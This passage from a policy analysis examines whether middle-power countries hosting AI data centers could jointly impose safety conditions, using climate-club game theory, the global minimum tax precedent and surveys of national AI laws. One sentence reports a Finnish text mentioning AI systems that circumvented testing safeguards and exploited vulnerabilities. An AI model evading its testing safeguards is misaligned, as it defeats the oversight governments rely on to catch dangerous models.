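Some customers can't accept a foreign site. Data laws keep some work in the country, and a military may not want its intelligence analysis to depend on a data center abroad. Industrial robots need a data center nearby only if they can't do the computing on board.

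Some hosts may lose training work whatever safety conditions they set. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that copyright law may make frontier training difficult in some countries. If a developer trains elsewhere for that reason, the coalition shouldn't attribute the loss to its safety conditions.

A developer could easily train a model in Texas, copy the weights to data centers in France and Japan, and serve local customers from there. The French and Japanese sites would register their chips, pass security audits and report incidents, but no coalition inspector would see the training run. The coalition might lose little compute, because most of the largest runs would have taken place in the United States anyway, but it would lose most of the information the inspection duty was meant to provide.

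Hosts could respond by requiring tests for models served in their data centers as well as those trained there. A model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations anywhere in the world could then run in the coalition's data centers only after independent tests. A developer that refused would have to serve its customers from outside the coalition and would lose those whose work must stay in the country. Under this rule, evaluators could examine a finished model that was trained in Texas, although inspectors still couldn't see the training run.

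A company could also divide its chips among several buildings. If registration is required only for sites with at least 10,000 chips, five sites with 9,000 chips each would be exempt. The host can prevent this by counting all the chips that one operator runs in the country.

Companies can move computing out of existing data centers somewhat more easily than the size of the sites suggests. Chips and other computing equipment make up roughly 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost, and the Carnegie model assumes that companies replace chips every four years. At each replacement, a company can install the new chips in another country. But it would leave behind a building with a working grid connection, which is valuable where others wait years for one, so it would probably use the old site for other work or rent it out.

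### What earlier restrictions did

Past restrictions moved data centers, though often not far. Some developers are reportedly turning from Germany to Belgium because of Germany's grid backlog, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Since both countries are in the EU, such moves would not count as leakage from a coalition that included the whole bloc.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and reopened applications in 2022 with stricter efficiency requirements. Meanwhile, developers built heavily in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor had cheaper land, so the pause can't explain all of its growth. In the Netherlands, Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer froze new data centers for about a year from 2019. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin a few years later, but the existing sites stayed.

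Local moratoriums in the United States may be having a similar effect. Archie Hall of The Economist, quoted in Tom's Hardware, guesses that they affect where companies build data centers more than whether they build them. A project can also avoid a moratorium without moving. Brownsville, Texas, has a moratorium, but it doesn't apply to a data center SpaceX plans there because the city removed the land from its limits.

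These cases probably overstate how many companies would leave because of the common package. A developer that can't get a permit or a grid connection has to go elsewhere, while one that faces a $20 million annual duty can pay it and stay. But the Singaporean, Dutch and Irish restrictions mostly affected ordinary cloud sites, which had reason to stay close to their customers. Johor was near enough to serve Singapore. A company choosing where to train a model has many more options, so a coalition of neighboring countries would have more trouble keeping it.

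## Can a club of hosts hold together where a single host would give way?

Even if few projects leave the coalition, its members can still take projects from one another. After Arland, Belmark and Corvia adopt the same four conditions, a company can ask any of them for a waiver, and no higher authority can make that government refuse. Economists have studied this problem mostly in climate policy, where each government wants the others to cut emissions but would rather not pay for its own cuts. One remedy they have proposed is a club, a group of states that share a rule and give each other benefits outsiders do not get.

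### The climate club

A country pays the full cost of its emission cuts but gets only part of the benefit, because the cuts slow warming everywhere. It can also free ride, enjoying other countries' cuts without making its own. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimated the effect with a simple model in which countries differ only in size. In the model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price, through a tax or tradable permits, equal to the damage a ton of carbon dioxide does to that country. If a ton does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of the world economy charges $2.50.

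In this model, the average price as a fraction of the best common price equals the sum of the squares of the countries' shares of world output. For ten equal countries, that is 10 × 0.1², or 10 percent. With the real sizes of national economies, it is about 12 percent.

Treaties improve on this less than one might expect. Two countries gain if each also counts the damage its emissions do to the other. But each new member raises the price that all members must charge for emissions, so a country saves more by leaving while the others keep cutting. If the countries are identical, only groups of two or three hold together. Ten such countries would form five pairs and charge a fifth of the price that would be best for all ten.

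Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, therefore proposed a club with a minimum carbon price and a flat tariff on all imports from countries outside it. Many earlier proposals would have taxed only the carbon in imported goods. Such a tax would barely affect American coal plants, because the United States exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates. The flat tariff makes staying out expensive and costs the members little, because a country that imposes a small tariff usually gains at the expense of the countries that pay it.

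Suppose the club charges $25 a ton, all other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, the United States would lose $1.2 billion a year as a member and gain $7 billion as an outsider, since other countries' cuts would reduce its climate damage at almost no cost to itself. With a 4 percent tariff, it would gain $35.5 billion as a member and lose $8.6 billion as an outsider.

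Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions under four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent. No region joined without a tariff. At $25 a ton, tariffs of 2 percent or more were enough for full participation. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5 percent to achieve most of the possible gains, and at $100 even 10 percent did not bring everyone in. A higher carbon price raises the cost of membership much more than the cost of facing the tariff. By the same logic, a benefit that keeps hosts committed to a light reporting duty may be too small to keep them committed to inspecting large training runs.

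Nordhaus also ran simulations without penalties, starting with a coalition of the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The coalition collapsed every time.

Nordhaus acknowledges weaknesses in his proposal. The tariff would clash with existing trade treaties, so he wants governments to amend them to allow it and to forbid retaliation. His simulations cover a single period and assume that no outsider retaliates and that governments maximize national income, which leaves out ideology and short-sightedness. He also warns that linking climate policy to trade could damage an open trading system that took decades to negotiate.

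### Agreements without an enforcer

The economist Scott Barrett had reached a similar result about treaties two decades earlier, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He starts from the fact that no third party can enforce an environmental treaty, so each member must find it worthwhile to comply. In both of his models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem.

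One of the models is a repeated game, in which countries make the same choice repeatedly and can punish a country that cheated last time. Barrett requires the punishment to be "renegotiation-proof", meaning that the other countries must still want to carry it out when the time comes. If punishing the cheat also hurts them, they will prefer to forgive it, and a government that expects forgiveness has little reason to comply.

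A penalty from outside the agreement can avoid this problem. Nordhaus gives the example of a whaling treaty whose members tax imports from a country that breaks it. He also reports that Barrett's later review of treaties found very few that made countries invest much more in a global good than they otherwise would have, and that those few had outside penalties.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate. He recommends separate but linked agreements for individual greenhouse gases. Hosts could split the common package the same way, with one agreement on reporting, another on security and so on. A host that gave in to a company over inspections would then still belong to the reporting agreement. But if leaving the inspection agreement had no consequences under the others, companies would find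 it easier to ask a host to leave it.

### A game with five hosts

Suppose five hosts each have data center projects worth 10 units. If all five adopt the common conditions, each loses 1.5 units to countries outside the group. A host that then waives its conditions gains 4 units, 1 from each of the other four. Each host values its own conditions at *v*, in the same units, and gets club benefits worth *g* as long as it keeps those conditions.

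A host is better off joining if *v* + *g* is more than 1.5, because it then gains more from the rule than it loses to outsiders. It is better off staying only if *v* + *g* is more than 4, which is what a waiver would bring in. Between 1.5 and 4, all five hosts are better off with the rule than without it, but each would do better still if it alone broke the rule. Barrett expects free riding in this situation.

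The table uses *v* = 1 and *g* = 1.5, for a total of 2.5. It shows what each host ends up with, assuming projects lost to outsiders do not return in the short run.

| Hosts that waive | Each host that keeps the conditions | Each host that waives them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | – |
| One | 10 | 12.5 |
| Two | 9 | 11.5 |
| Four | 7 | 9.5 |
| All five | – | 8.5 |

Each host has 11 units if all five keep the rule, compared with 10 if they had never made an agreement. But a host gains 1.5 by waiving its conditions, whatever the others do, because the waiver is worth 4 units and the host gives up 2.5. If the others keep their conditions, it takes projects from them, and if they have already waived theirs, it stops losing projects to them. If all five waive for this reason, each ends up with 8.5 until outside projects return.

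A host that imposed the conditions alone would lose 4 units to the other hosts and 1.5 to outsiders, so it would have to value its conditions at more than 5.5, over half the value of all its projects. Common conditions therefore make the rule much easier to adopt, but they help much less in keeping it. If a host that waived the conditions could also win back the 1.5 units from outsiders, staying in the club would be worthwhile only if it valued the conditions at more than 5.5, the same threshold as for a host acting alone. Joining the club would then not reduce the temptation to waive them, and the club would depend entirely on *g* and on what happens to a host that breaks its word.

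The threshold also assumes that a host loses all of *v* when it waives its conditions. That is reasonable for a security audit, which protects the host's own site, but less so for inspections of training runs, which may make models safer for everyone. Suppose *v* is 3 and each host's conditions contribute 0.6 of it to every member. A host that waives its conditions then loses only 0.6, and *g* would have to exceed 3.4 instead of 1 to keep it in the club.

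Some club benefits also shrink when a member leaves. If each partner is worth 0.75 to a host and *v* is 1.5, a host with four partners gets 4.5 and stays. If one partner leaves after an election, the remaining hosts get 3.75 each, and all of them do better by waiving the conditions. A host would not keep the conditions in a club of two either, so the agreement should take effect only when all five have ratified it.

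Because companies keep proposing new projects, hosts can also punish a waiver later. In the table, a host that cheats gains 1.5 once. If the other four respond by dropping their own conditions for later projects, each host gets 10 per round instead of 11, and after two more rounds the cheat has lost more than it gained. A minister who expects to leave office after one more round may still accept the offer. The other four would also have to accept 10 when they could get 11 by forgiving the cheat. Barrett's test is meant to expose this weakness.

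### What members could give each other

Nordhaus says a club needs a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders at little cost to themselves. Few benefits available to hosts fully meet this condition, and several go mainly to companies.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a mutual fast track for investment screening, the review in which a government can block a foreign investment on security grounds. It would cover bodies such as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States and its counterparts in the EU, Australia, Canada and Japan. The same paper recommends that each country separately speed up building permits. Hosts could combine the two measures, so that an operator that accepts the common conditions gets quick screening and permits in every member country.

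This would work mostly by changing what companies ask for. Suppose a company plans a 100-megawatt site in each of the five hosts, and the fast track saves it three months at each. In the Carnegie model, a three-month delay costs about $178 million for an American site. At that rate, losing the fast track in four countries would cost the company more than $700 million. A waiver in the fifth would save it about $168 million, the illustrative cost of the common package, so it would have no reason to ask for one. A company that wants only one site has much less to lose.

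However, the other four hosts would have to slow down projects they want, and a government whose region is waiting for jobs might refuse. They could reduce this problem by removing the company from the fast track only for new applications, and by making the removal automatic so that no minister has to order it. A host can offer fast permits on its own, so only the faster permits a company gets in the other member states would count as a club benefit.

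An approval valid in all member states would save companies from repeating the same tests and audits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues include mutual recognition of safety tests among the policies that allied governments could adopt. Hosts would also save inspectors' time, which matters most to those with small agencies. If a member waived its conditions, the others would stop accepting its approvals, which would be easy and do them little harm. Working out how one inspection could serve several governments would be harder.

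Shared procurement could be worth more. The five governments could agree to buy AI services only from data centers that meet the conditions. A host that waived them would make its sites ineligible for public contracts in the other four countries. Since 1 percent more revenue would cover the illustrative cost of the conditions, the contracts would not need to be large compared with a site's private business. But governments would pay more if the rule left them with fewer bidders, and much of the work may have to stay in their own country anyway.

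Evaluation results are easy to share because two governments can use the same test report. They would be most valuable to hosts that can't test frontier models themselves. A country with a strong testing body, such as Britain, would give more than it got and might want something else in return. Members could withhold routine reports from a host that broke the rules, but they could hardly withhold a warning about a dangerous model that their own citizens were also using.

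Members might also pay each other, for example by sharing tax revenue from data centers or compensating a host that turned down a project. Nordhaus left such payments out because they can make a coalition unstable. Suppose three countries split a gain of 300 equally and decide by majority. Two of them can propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of them more than 110 to form a new majority, and this can repeat without end. Hosts that want a shared fund would do better to fix the shares in advance than to bargain over each project.

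### Rewards and penalties

In the game, a penalty *p* on a host that waives has the same effect as a reward of the same size for staying. A host stays if *v* + *g* + *p* is more than 4. With *v* + *g* at 2.5, a penalty of 1.6 would be enough, and the other four hosts could impose it by each withdrawing something worth 0.4 units.

But only the reward encourages governments to create the club in the first place. Five hosts that expect to keep the rule don't expect to face the penalty, and a government that fears it may one day have to break the rule might refuse to sign because of the penalty. Once the club exists, a penalty on outsiders can also push a hesitant country to join, as Nordhaus's tariff does.

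These hosts would find it hard to penalize outsiders. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, would be outside the club, and the hosts' own companies and ministries use models that run there. A charge on AI services from American data centers would raise prices for the members' own users. In Nordhaus's simulations, the tariff on outsiders was also much less effective when the club had few members, because outsiders could trade with everyone else. The five hosts have so little of the world's AI compute that their power over outsiders would come mainly from the customers in their own countries. They could start with rewards and reserve penalties for members that have agreed in advance to be penalized.

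### Where the climate analogy breaks down

Every country emits carbon dioxide, and each government can tax emissions on its own territory, but frontier AI compute belongs to a few companies, most of them American. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. A company of that size can make a host government an offer that many small emitters could not.

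Suppose one company controls a quarter of the projects in the game, or 2.5 units in each of the five countries. If it promised to move all of them to the first host that waived the conditions, that host would gain 10 units instead of the 4 it would gain in the original game. The company couldn't easily keep the promise, because one country may not have enough electricity and some customers need sites nearby. But moving even half of them would bring the host 5 units, which is still more than 4.

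The small number of companies also helps the hosts, because five governments can watch a handful of operators far more easily than a climate club can watch every factory and power plant. An operator with sites in all five countries depends on all five governments, so the threat to remove it from the fast track could work.

Hosts would still have trouble checking each other. Nordhaus prefers a carbon price to separate emission targets partly because countries can negotiate over a single number. But the common package has four duties, and a host can quietly waive one by sending inspectors late or accepting a vague report. The other members might notice only when a company changed its plans. They could require each host to publish the terms it gives every large data center, including electricity discounts and exemptions, so that a company could no longer mislead Belmark about Arland's terms.

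Free riding may be a smaller problem than it is with carbon emissions. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, while stolen model weights or a break-in at a local hospital may harm the host directly. A government therefore benefits from requiring security and incident notification even if no other country does. Inspecting training runs is closer to the climate case, since a dangerous model can reach every country.

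The largest difference is that one powerful government backs the companies. Nordhaus could assume there would be no retaliation because his club was only a blueprint, but hosts can't assume that the United States will stay out of a dispute over rules on its largest companies. The global minimum tax shows how such a dispute can go.

### The global minimum tax

Governments used to compete for multinational companies by offering low taxes, much as hosts compete for data centers by offering easy terms. In 2021, they agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15 percent for large multinationals. By January 2026, more than 65 countries had begun to implement the agreement, according to CBA Newsroom's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026).

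The agreement sets a minimum tax rate of 15 percent and allows other countries to collect the difference if a low-tax country doesn't. Suppose a company books $100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 9 percent. Leaving aside deductions, the company owes another $6 million to reach the minimum. The low-tax country can collect that money itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company has its headquarters can collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule". The company pays $15 million in every case, so the 9 percent rate gives it no tax advantage, and the low-tax country loses the $6 million to other governments if it doesn't collect it.

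Nordhaus's tariff penalizes a government for staying out of the club, while the top-up tax removes the reason to break the rule without requiring any country to punish another. Each country gains by collecting the tax, which largely solves Barrett's problem of a threat that nobody wants to carry out.

Hosts could copy part of this. If Arland stopped asking for reports, Belmark could require any operator with a site in Belmark to report its chips in Arland as well. If Arland waived the test of a finished model, Belmark could demand the test before the model ran in its own data centers. The company would then save little by moving to Arland, and the 4 units that a waiver brings would shrink toward zero. But Belmark can't send inspectors into a building in Arland or check who has keys to the chip hall there, so the top-up principle suits reporting and model evaluation much better than security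 audits and other physical inspections.

It also depends on other countries' freedom to act against the company, and American companies have now escaped much of that pressure. The Trump administration objected to foreign top-up taxes on American groups and demanded an exemption, as Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* reported. In 2025, Congress was considering section 899. According to IBFD (2025), a tax research organization, the measure would have put surcharges on investors from countries whose taxes the United States regarded as discriminatory.

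In June 2025, the G7 (2025) accepted that groups with American parent companies should be fully exempt from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules, on both domestic and foreign profits. It called the removal of section 899 from the American bill "crucial" to this understanding. It also justified the exemption by citing the minimum taxes the United States already applies to its companies.

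On January 5, 2026, the 147 countries and jurisdictions in the wider tax forum adopted this "side-by-side" arrangement. It sets the top-up tax under those two rules to zero for groups from qualifying countries, for fiscal years beginning on or after January 1, 2026. Only the United States qualified when the deal was announced, according to the accounting network RSM. The law firm Skadden (2026) notes that a review due by 2029 may change the system.

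Domestic top-up taxes survived. OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* describes them as a primary mechanism for protecting local tax bases, and Martínez (2026), in *The OECD “Side-by-Side” Package (Pillar 2)*, stresses that American groups did not get a full exemption. In a statement quoted by CFO Dive, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise recognized American tax sovereignty over the worldwide operations of American companies and other countries' sovereignty over "business activity within their own borders".

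The case is only partial evidence about data centers. Congress had a specific countermeasure ready on tax, and the G7 statement doesn't show whether the other governments would have conceded without that countermeasure. But Bessent's distinction would favor a rule that Arland applies to a building in Arland over one that Belmark applies to an American company because of what it did in Arland. The United States could also ask for an exemption by arguing that it has comparable rules at home, as it did with its own minimum taxes.

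Exempting American companies would matter more in a club of hosts than in the tax agreement, because they operate between 48 and 84 percent of the projects by value in Richardson and colleagues' sample. Suppose the same range holds for the five hosts, and a top-up rule removes the gain from a waiver for all other companies. The exemption would then restore between 1.9 and 3.4 of the original 4 units of gain. Hosts with *v* + *g* of 2.5 would keep the conditions if the gain were 1.9 and waive them if it were 3.4.

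## Do the candidate hosts want the same things?

The five-host game gave every host the same values. Real governments differ in how much they want inspections, how badly they need investment and how exposed they are to American pressure. They also start from different laws, so a condition that mostly repeats existing EU law could require a new statute in Canada.

### What their laws already require

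Schwab and colleagues compared these laws across twenty middle-power jurisdictions. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They split each law, guideline or strategy into individual provisions and sorted them into four areas covering systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, banning and monitoring dangerous uses, and serious incident reporting. When a complete search turned up nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

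The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85, or 22 percent, were in binding law. The EU had the most with 26, followed by Brazil with 18, Britain with 12 and South Korea with 8. Japan had none, and France and Germany had none apart from EU law.

Rules on testing or checking AI were common, but only six of the 136 provisions were binding. The paper's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model's developer, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as such a duty, so South Korea may be an exception. Only EU law requires developers to report serious incidents.

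The mapping is a limited guide to hosting because it leaves out national security rules, includes no Nordic country, and covers AI models and their uses rather than the buildings they run in. Some hosts already regulate the buildings. NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires member states to impose security and incident-reporting duties on data center providers. A 2023 EU directive requires data centers of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use. Neither law requires data centers to report who is renting the chips or what model those customers are training.

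### Britain

Britain wants American data centers and wants to lead in AI testing. On April 28, 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she said other countries had taken an interest after the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. She promised that in July she would publish best practice on evaluating models. She also said this work should not be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States.

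In a speech the same day, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) argued that Britain needed greater control over AI. She planned to get it by making Britain an "indispensable partner" in a few technologies while continuing to "welcome inward investment", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. Computer Weekly's *Liz Kendall talks up work with ‘middle power nations’ on sovereign tech* reported that the government is funding this with grants of £1 million to £9 million from a new Sovereign AI Fund. These grants are small compared with the £2 billion data center at Loughton that Microsoft later abandoned. Britain offers operators the AI Growth Zones.

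Britain asks little of developers in return. All twelve of its binding provisions are in two laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. The AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to submit models, and warns that its access to models before release has been under threat. A hosting condition could give the institute a legal claim to that access, at least for models that run in British data centers.

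The government has since become more willing to legislate. As AI minister, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that early laws against child labor achieved little until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison applies to the common package, since a duty to report chips would also achieve little if nobody checked the reports.

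Britain would probably accept the duties on security and incident notification, because it already treats data centers as critical national infrastructure and is considering a law on incident reports. It would probably also accept reporting and the evaluation of finished models. It is less certain to accept inspections of training runs, because ministers who have just seen OpenAI pause one project and Microsoft leave another may hesitate to be the first to ask for them. These judgments, like those about the other hosts below, are inferences from each country's policy.

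### Canada

Canada has campaigned for cooperation more openly than Britain. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called a meeting of like-minded ministers on September 18, and that Prime Minister Carney signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models three days later. In November, his office published the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which refers to a "common responsibility" to build safe and secure AI.

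Canadian law lags behind this diplomacy. Schwab and colleagues found no Canadian duty to report serious AI incidents. An expert they interviewed did not expect a general AI law, because the government prioritizes commercializing AI. The expert also said Canada's voluntary code had little influence because the major frontier developers had not signed it. But Canada is building its ability to test models. In its 2026 AI strategy, the government promises to expand the national safety institute, and the country's research council recently advertised for people to evaluate frontier models.

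Canada offers investors large sites and public money. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary by three guest contributors to the British defense think tank RUSI, puts Canada's program for domestic AI compute at £1.1 billion. Canada also has close security ties to the United States. Even its new partnership with Britain will send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that both countries share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

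Canada would probably accept security audits and incident notification, and it would welcome shared evaluations. Its response to customer reporting and training-run inspections is harder to predict, because the government wants the industry to grow. Canada may be more willing to accept these duties in a coalition than alone.

### Japan

Japan regulates AI mostly through guidance. Its 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI makes suppliers complete check sheets and submit to testing. Officials verify a system before release and again after a major update to its model. The guideline formally applies only to companies that sell to the government, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of security screening for telecommunications suppliers, which the government issued as guidance. It didn't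 name the company the screening was aimed at, but everyone knew which one it was.

Japan could therefore adopt a hosting condition without passing a law, and domestic companies might follow it. An American cloud company is less certain to treat guidance the same way. The other hosts would also have to decide whether to accept an unwritten expectation as equivalent to their own legal duties.

Japan depends on the United States for chips and defense. Brookings describes Noetra, a project in which 44 companies and organizations have invested to build Japanese models for robots and industry. It plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules. Japan signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology. But Japan, South Korea, Britain and France were not among the first signatories of the September call, according to *Njëzet vende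 propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, an Albanian news report from Mesazhi.

Of the common conditions, Japan would most readily accept security standards, since they fit what it has already agreed with the United States. It could handle reporting and incident notification through guidance, although its existing incident duties apply only to public bodies and their suppliers. A legal right to inspect training runs would be a large change for Japan, which has no binding AI provisions in the mapping.

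### South Korea

South Korea has gone further than any other candidate outside the EU in writing binding rules for developers. Its Framework Act of 2025 and a decree of 2026 require them to assess and manage risks. The strictest rules apply only to state-of-the-art models that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and could have a severe impact. The act creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only provision for such reports is in voluntary guidelines, under which financial companies should report to their supervisor immediately.

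The government also wants Korean companies to build their own models and supports several competing groups. Brookings cites a ministry count of eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese. A hosting condition would therefore apply to Korean developers too if their training runs became large enough.

South Korea relies on American chip designs and, like Japan, on American forces for its defense. But American AI chips need the fast memory that Korean companies make. Brookings advises middle powers not to use products like this as a threat, since the United States could respond by restricting chips or putting pressure on security ties. The mutual dependence still gives both countries a reason to avoid a dispute.

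South Korea would probably accept security standards, reporting and evaluations above its own threshold. It would need a new rule for incident notification, which its legislation doesn't cover. Physical inspections are possible, but the country's large projects are still plans, so it has a strong reason to keep developers interested.

### The EU institutions

EU law already includes many of the evaluation and incident-reporting duties. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must test such a model by trying to make it misbehave and must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, can demand information, run its own evaluations, make a company restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. However, the developer can run the required tests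 itself, and Schwab and colleagues cite concerns that the office has too few resources.

These duties apply to developers that offer models in the EU, including models trained in Texas. They don't give a host government a record of the large clusters on its territory or a right to visit them. The common package would add both, along with audits designed to protect model weights.

The EU is also trying to attract data centers. In July 2026 the Commission opened a tender for up to seven AI gigafactories. The Commission is offering up to €10 billion in EU and national money and hopes to attract at least €20 billion in private investment. Brookings complains that member states still compete to host the sites, which is the problem common conditions are supposed to solve.

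The EU institutions would probably support all four duties in principle. The Commission's president endorsed the September call, and a chip register or security audit would fit existing EU law on data centers. On-site inspection of training runs would be new, and the Commission may be reluctant to reopen an AI Act whose implementation it has already delayed.

### France and Germany

France and Germany both apply the AI Act and have added only their own guidance and strategies, but their interests differ. France has large planned sites to protect and a national developer, Mistral, which Brookings says increasingly relies on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's financing and the sale of computing capacity.

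Schwab and colleagues estimate that Mistral's models and those of the Canadian company Cohere fall below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the package's inspection duty would not yet apply to either company. This makes the threshold easier for France and Canada to accept, but an American company might complain that the duty applied only to American companies.

France did not endorse the September call, and it initially opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica. It would probably apply reporting, security and incident duties if the whole EU did, but might resist inspections that could send training projects elsewhere.

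Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, did endorse the call. German sites are already slow to open, so Germany has less to lose from a reporting duty and more to gain from keeping other hosts from undercutting it. It would probably support all four conditions if the EU wrote them. Imposing them alone would make Germany even less attractive to data center developers, who already face slow grid connections there.

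### The Nordic countries

Finland and Norway, which launched the September call, would find it hard to reject its main demands at home. But the Nordic countries' cheap electricity attracts AI training in particular, so they could lose more projects than hosts that mainly serve local users if inspections were required.

Norway has begun to treat hosting as a security service for its allies. On November 12, 2026, it agreed with Britain to explore "secure and resilient commercial hosting of national compute assets and public workloads", according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two countries also plan to share methods for testing AI. If Britain keeps public data or runs government services in Norwegian data centers, it will want to know who can enter them. Norway could therefore use strict security standards to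 win customers.

The Nordic countries should find it easy to accept conditions on security and incident notification, and reporting would be only a small burden. The September call makes clear that at least Finland and Norway support evaluating models. It is much less clear whether the Nordic countries would let inspectors question a developer during a training run.

### A common starting point

Given the 22 percent figure, the hosts probably can't just recognize each other's existing laws, because most have too few. They do have similar institutions. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France and Germany all have a public body that studies or tests AI safety, but none of these bodies can force a company to change a model.

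A hosting permit could provide the missing consequence by letting a data center serve the largest models only after the institute had tested them. This would not require the institute to become a regulator or the host to have authority over a developer's headquarters in California.

The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would also fit the existing laws. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations falls under the strict rules in the EU but not in South Korea. A model above 10<sup>26</sup> meets the compute threshold in both, although South Korea's rules would cover it only if it also met two other tests or South Korea dropped them. The EU could keep its lower threshold for its own purposes.

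Incident notification needs more drafting. Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four elements: who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. Only three provisions in the sample state both a deadline and a consequence, and one of those is a rule for Brazilian courts. The common package lacks only the last element, so the hosts would still have to agree on a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of fast-track permits.

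### What should hosts use their leverage for?

Some analysts think the hosts should ask for something else, even if they could accept the same duties. A government has limited bargaining power over a company and may prefer to use it to secure a supply of AI or build its own industry.

Leicht argues that countries need access to strong AI models. Companies with weaker AI will lose to foreign rivals, he says, and ministries without good AI will struggle to handle a flood of AI-written filings and lawsuits. Countries also need strong models to defend themselves against attackers who have them. Middle powers lack the capital and chips to build frontier models, so he wants them to make "compute for access" agreements. In each, a government would support data centers on its territory, and a developer would guarantee service to the state and set terms for private customers.

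Leicht distinguishes three dangers for a country that imports AI. Its supplier may raise prices, so the country should be able to switch to another model. The supplier may also run short of computing power and serve other customers first, which is a reason to have several suppliers and some chips at home. In the worst case, a foreign government may cut off access altogether, so the country needs secure data centers for its most important work and perhaps a less capable model from a friendly country. The American government cut off access in June 2026 when, according to Brookings, it directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

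In other writing that Schwab and colleagues summarize, Leicht argues that rules made by middle powers were never likely to constrain frontier development and are now counterproductive. The EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, and the US government treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. He thinks middle powers should govern how people use AI instead. Most already do, and the mapping includes 90 prohibitions on uses of AI but only 24 on model capabilities.

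On this view, a host that insists on inspecting a training run may have nothing left to bargain with when it needs guaranteed computing power in a shortage. This is a serious objection to the inspection duty but a weak one to the rest of the package. If a developer promises a host a fifth of a data center's capacity, the host needs to know how many chips are running and who is renting them to check that promise. The reporting duty would provide that information. Leicht's secure data centers would also need audits.

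Brookings argues that middle powers should build more of their own capacity, because a country that relies on foreign models and cloud services can remain formally sovereign while losing practical control of its hospitals, industry and defense. In its words, "regulation without independent capability is dependence management". It recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, railways and health care, where buyers may pay extra for a supplier they trust.

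The plan would cost several hundred billion dollars, and Brookings acknowledges that existing European and national programs could provide only tens of billions. Leicht adds that governments tend to protect national champions by pushing their agencies and businesses to use inferior products. He would still keep national developers as a fallback, so he and Brookings disagree mainly about how much to spend on them. Noetra shows that a country can build its own models and still depend on American chips. A government in that position may be wary of hosting conditions the United States dislikes.

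A country has reason to want safety conditions because neither a supply contract nor a domestic industry protects it from a dangerous model built elsewhere. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland mentions AI systems that have circumvented testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his support by saying that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation". *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, the Straits Times article that quoted him, also noted that the declaration does not directly call for a slowdown. A government can therefore support testing and incident reports without trying to stop frontier development.

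The RUSI commentary goes further and argues that safety helps countries adopt AI. If Britain and Canada shared standards and tests, a company could qualify for both markets at once, and people would have more reason to trust its products. Safety conditions would then be part of a bargain over access, though the commentary does not estimate how much faster adoption would be.

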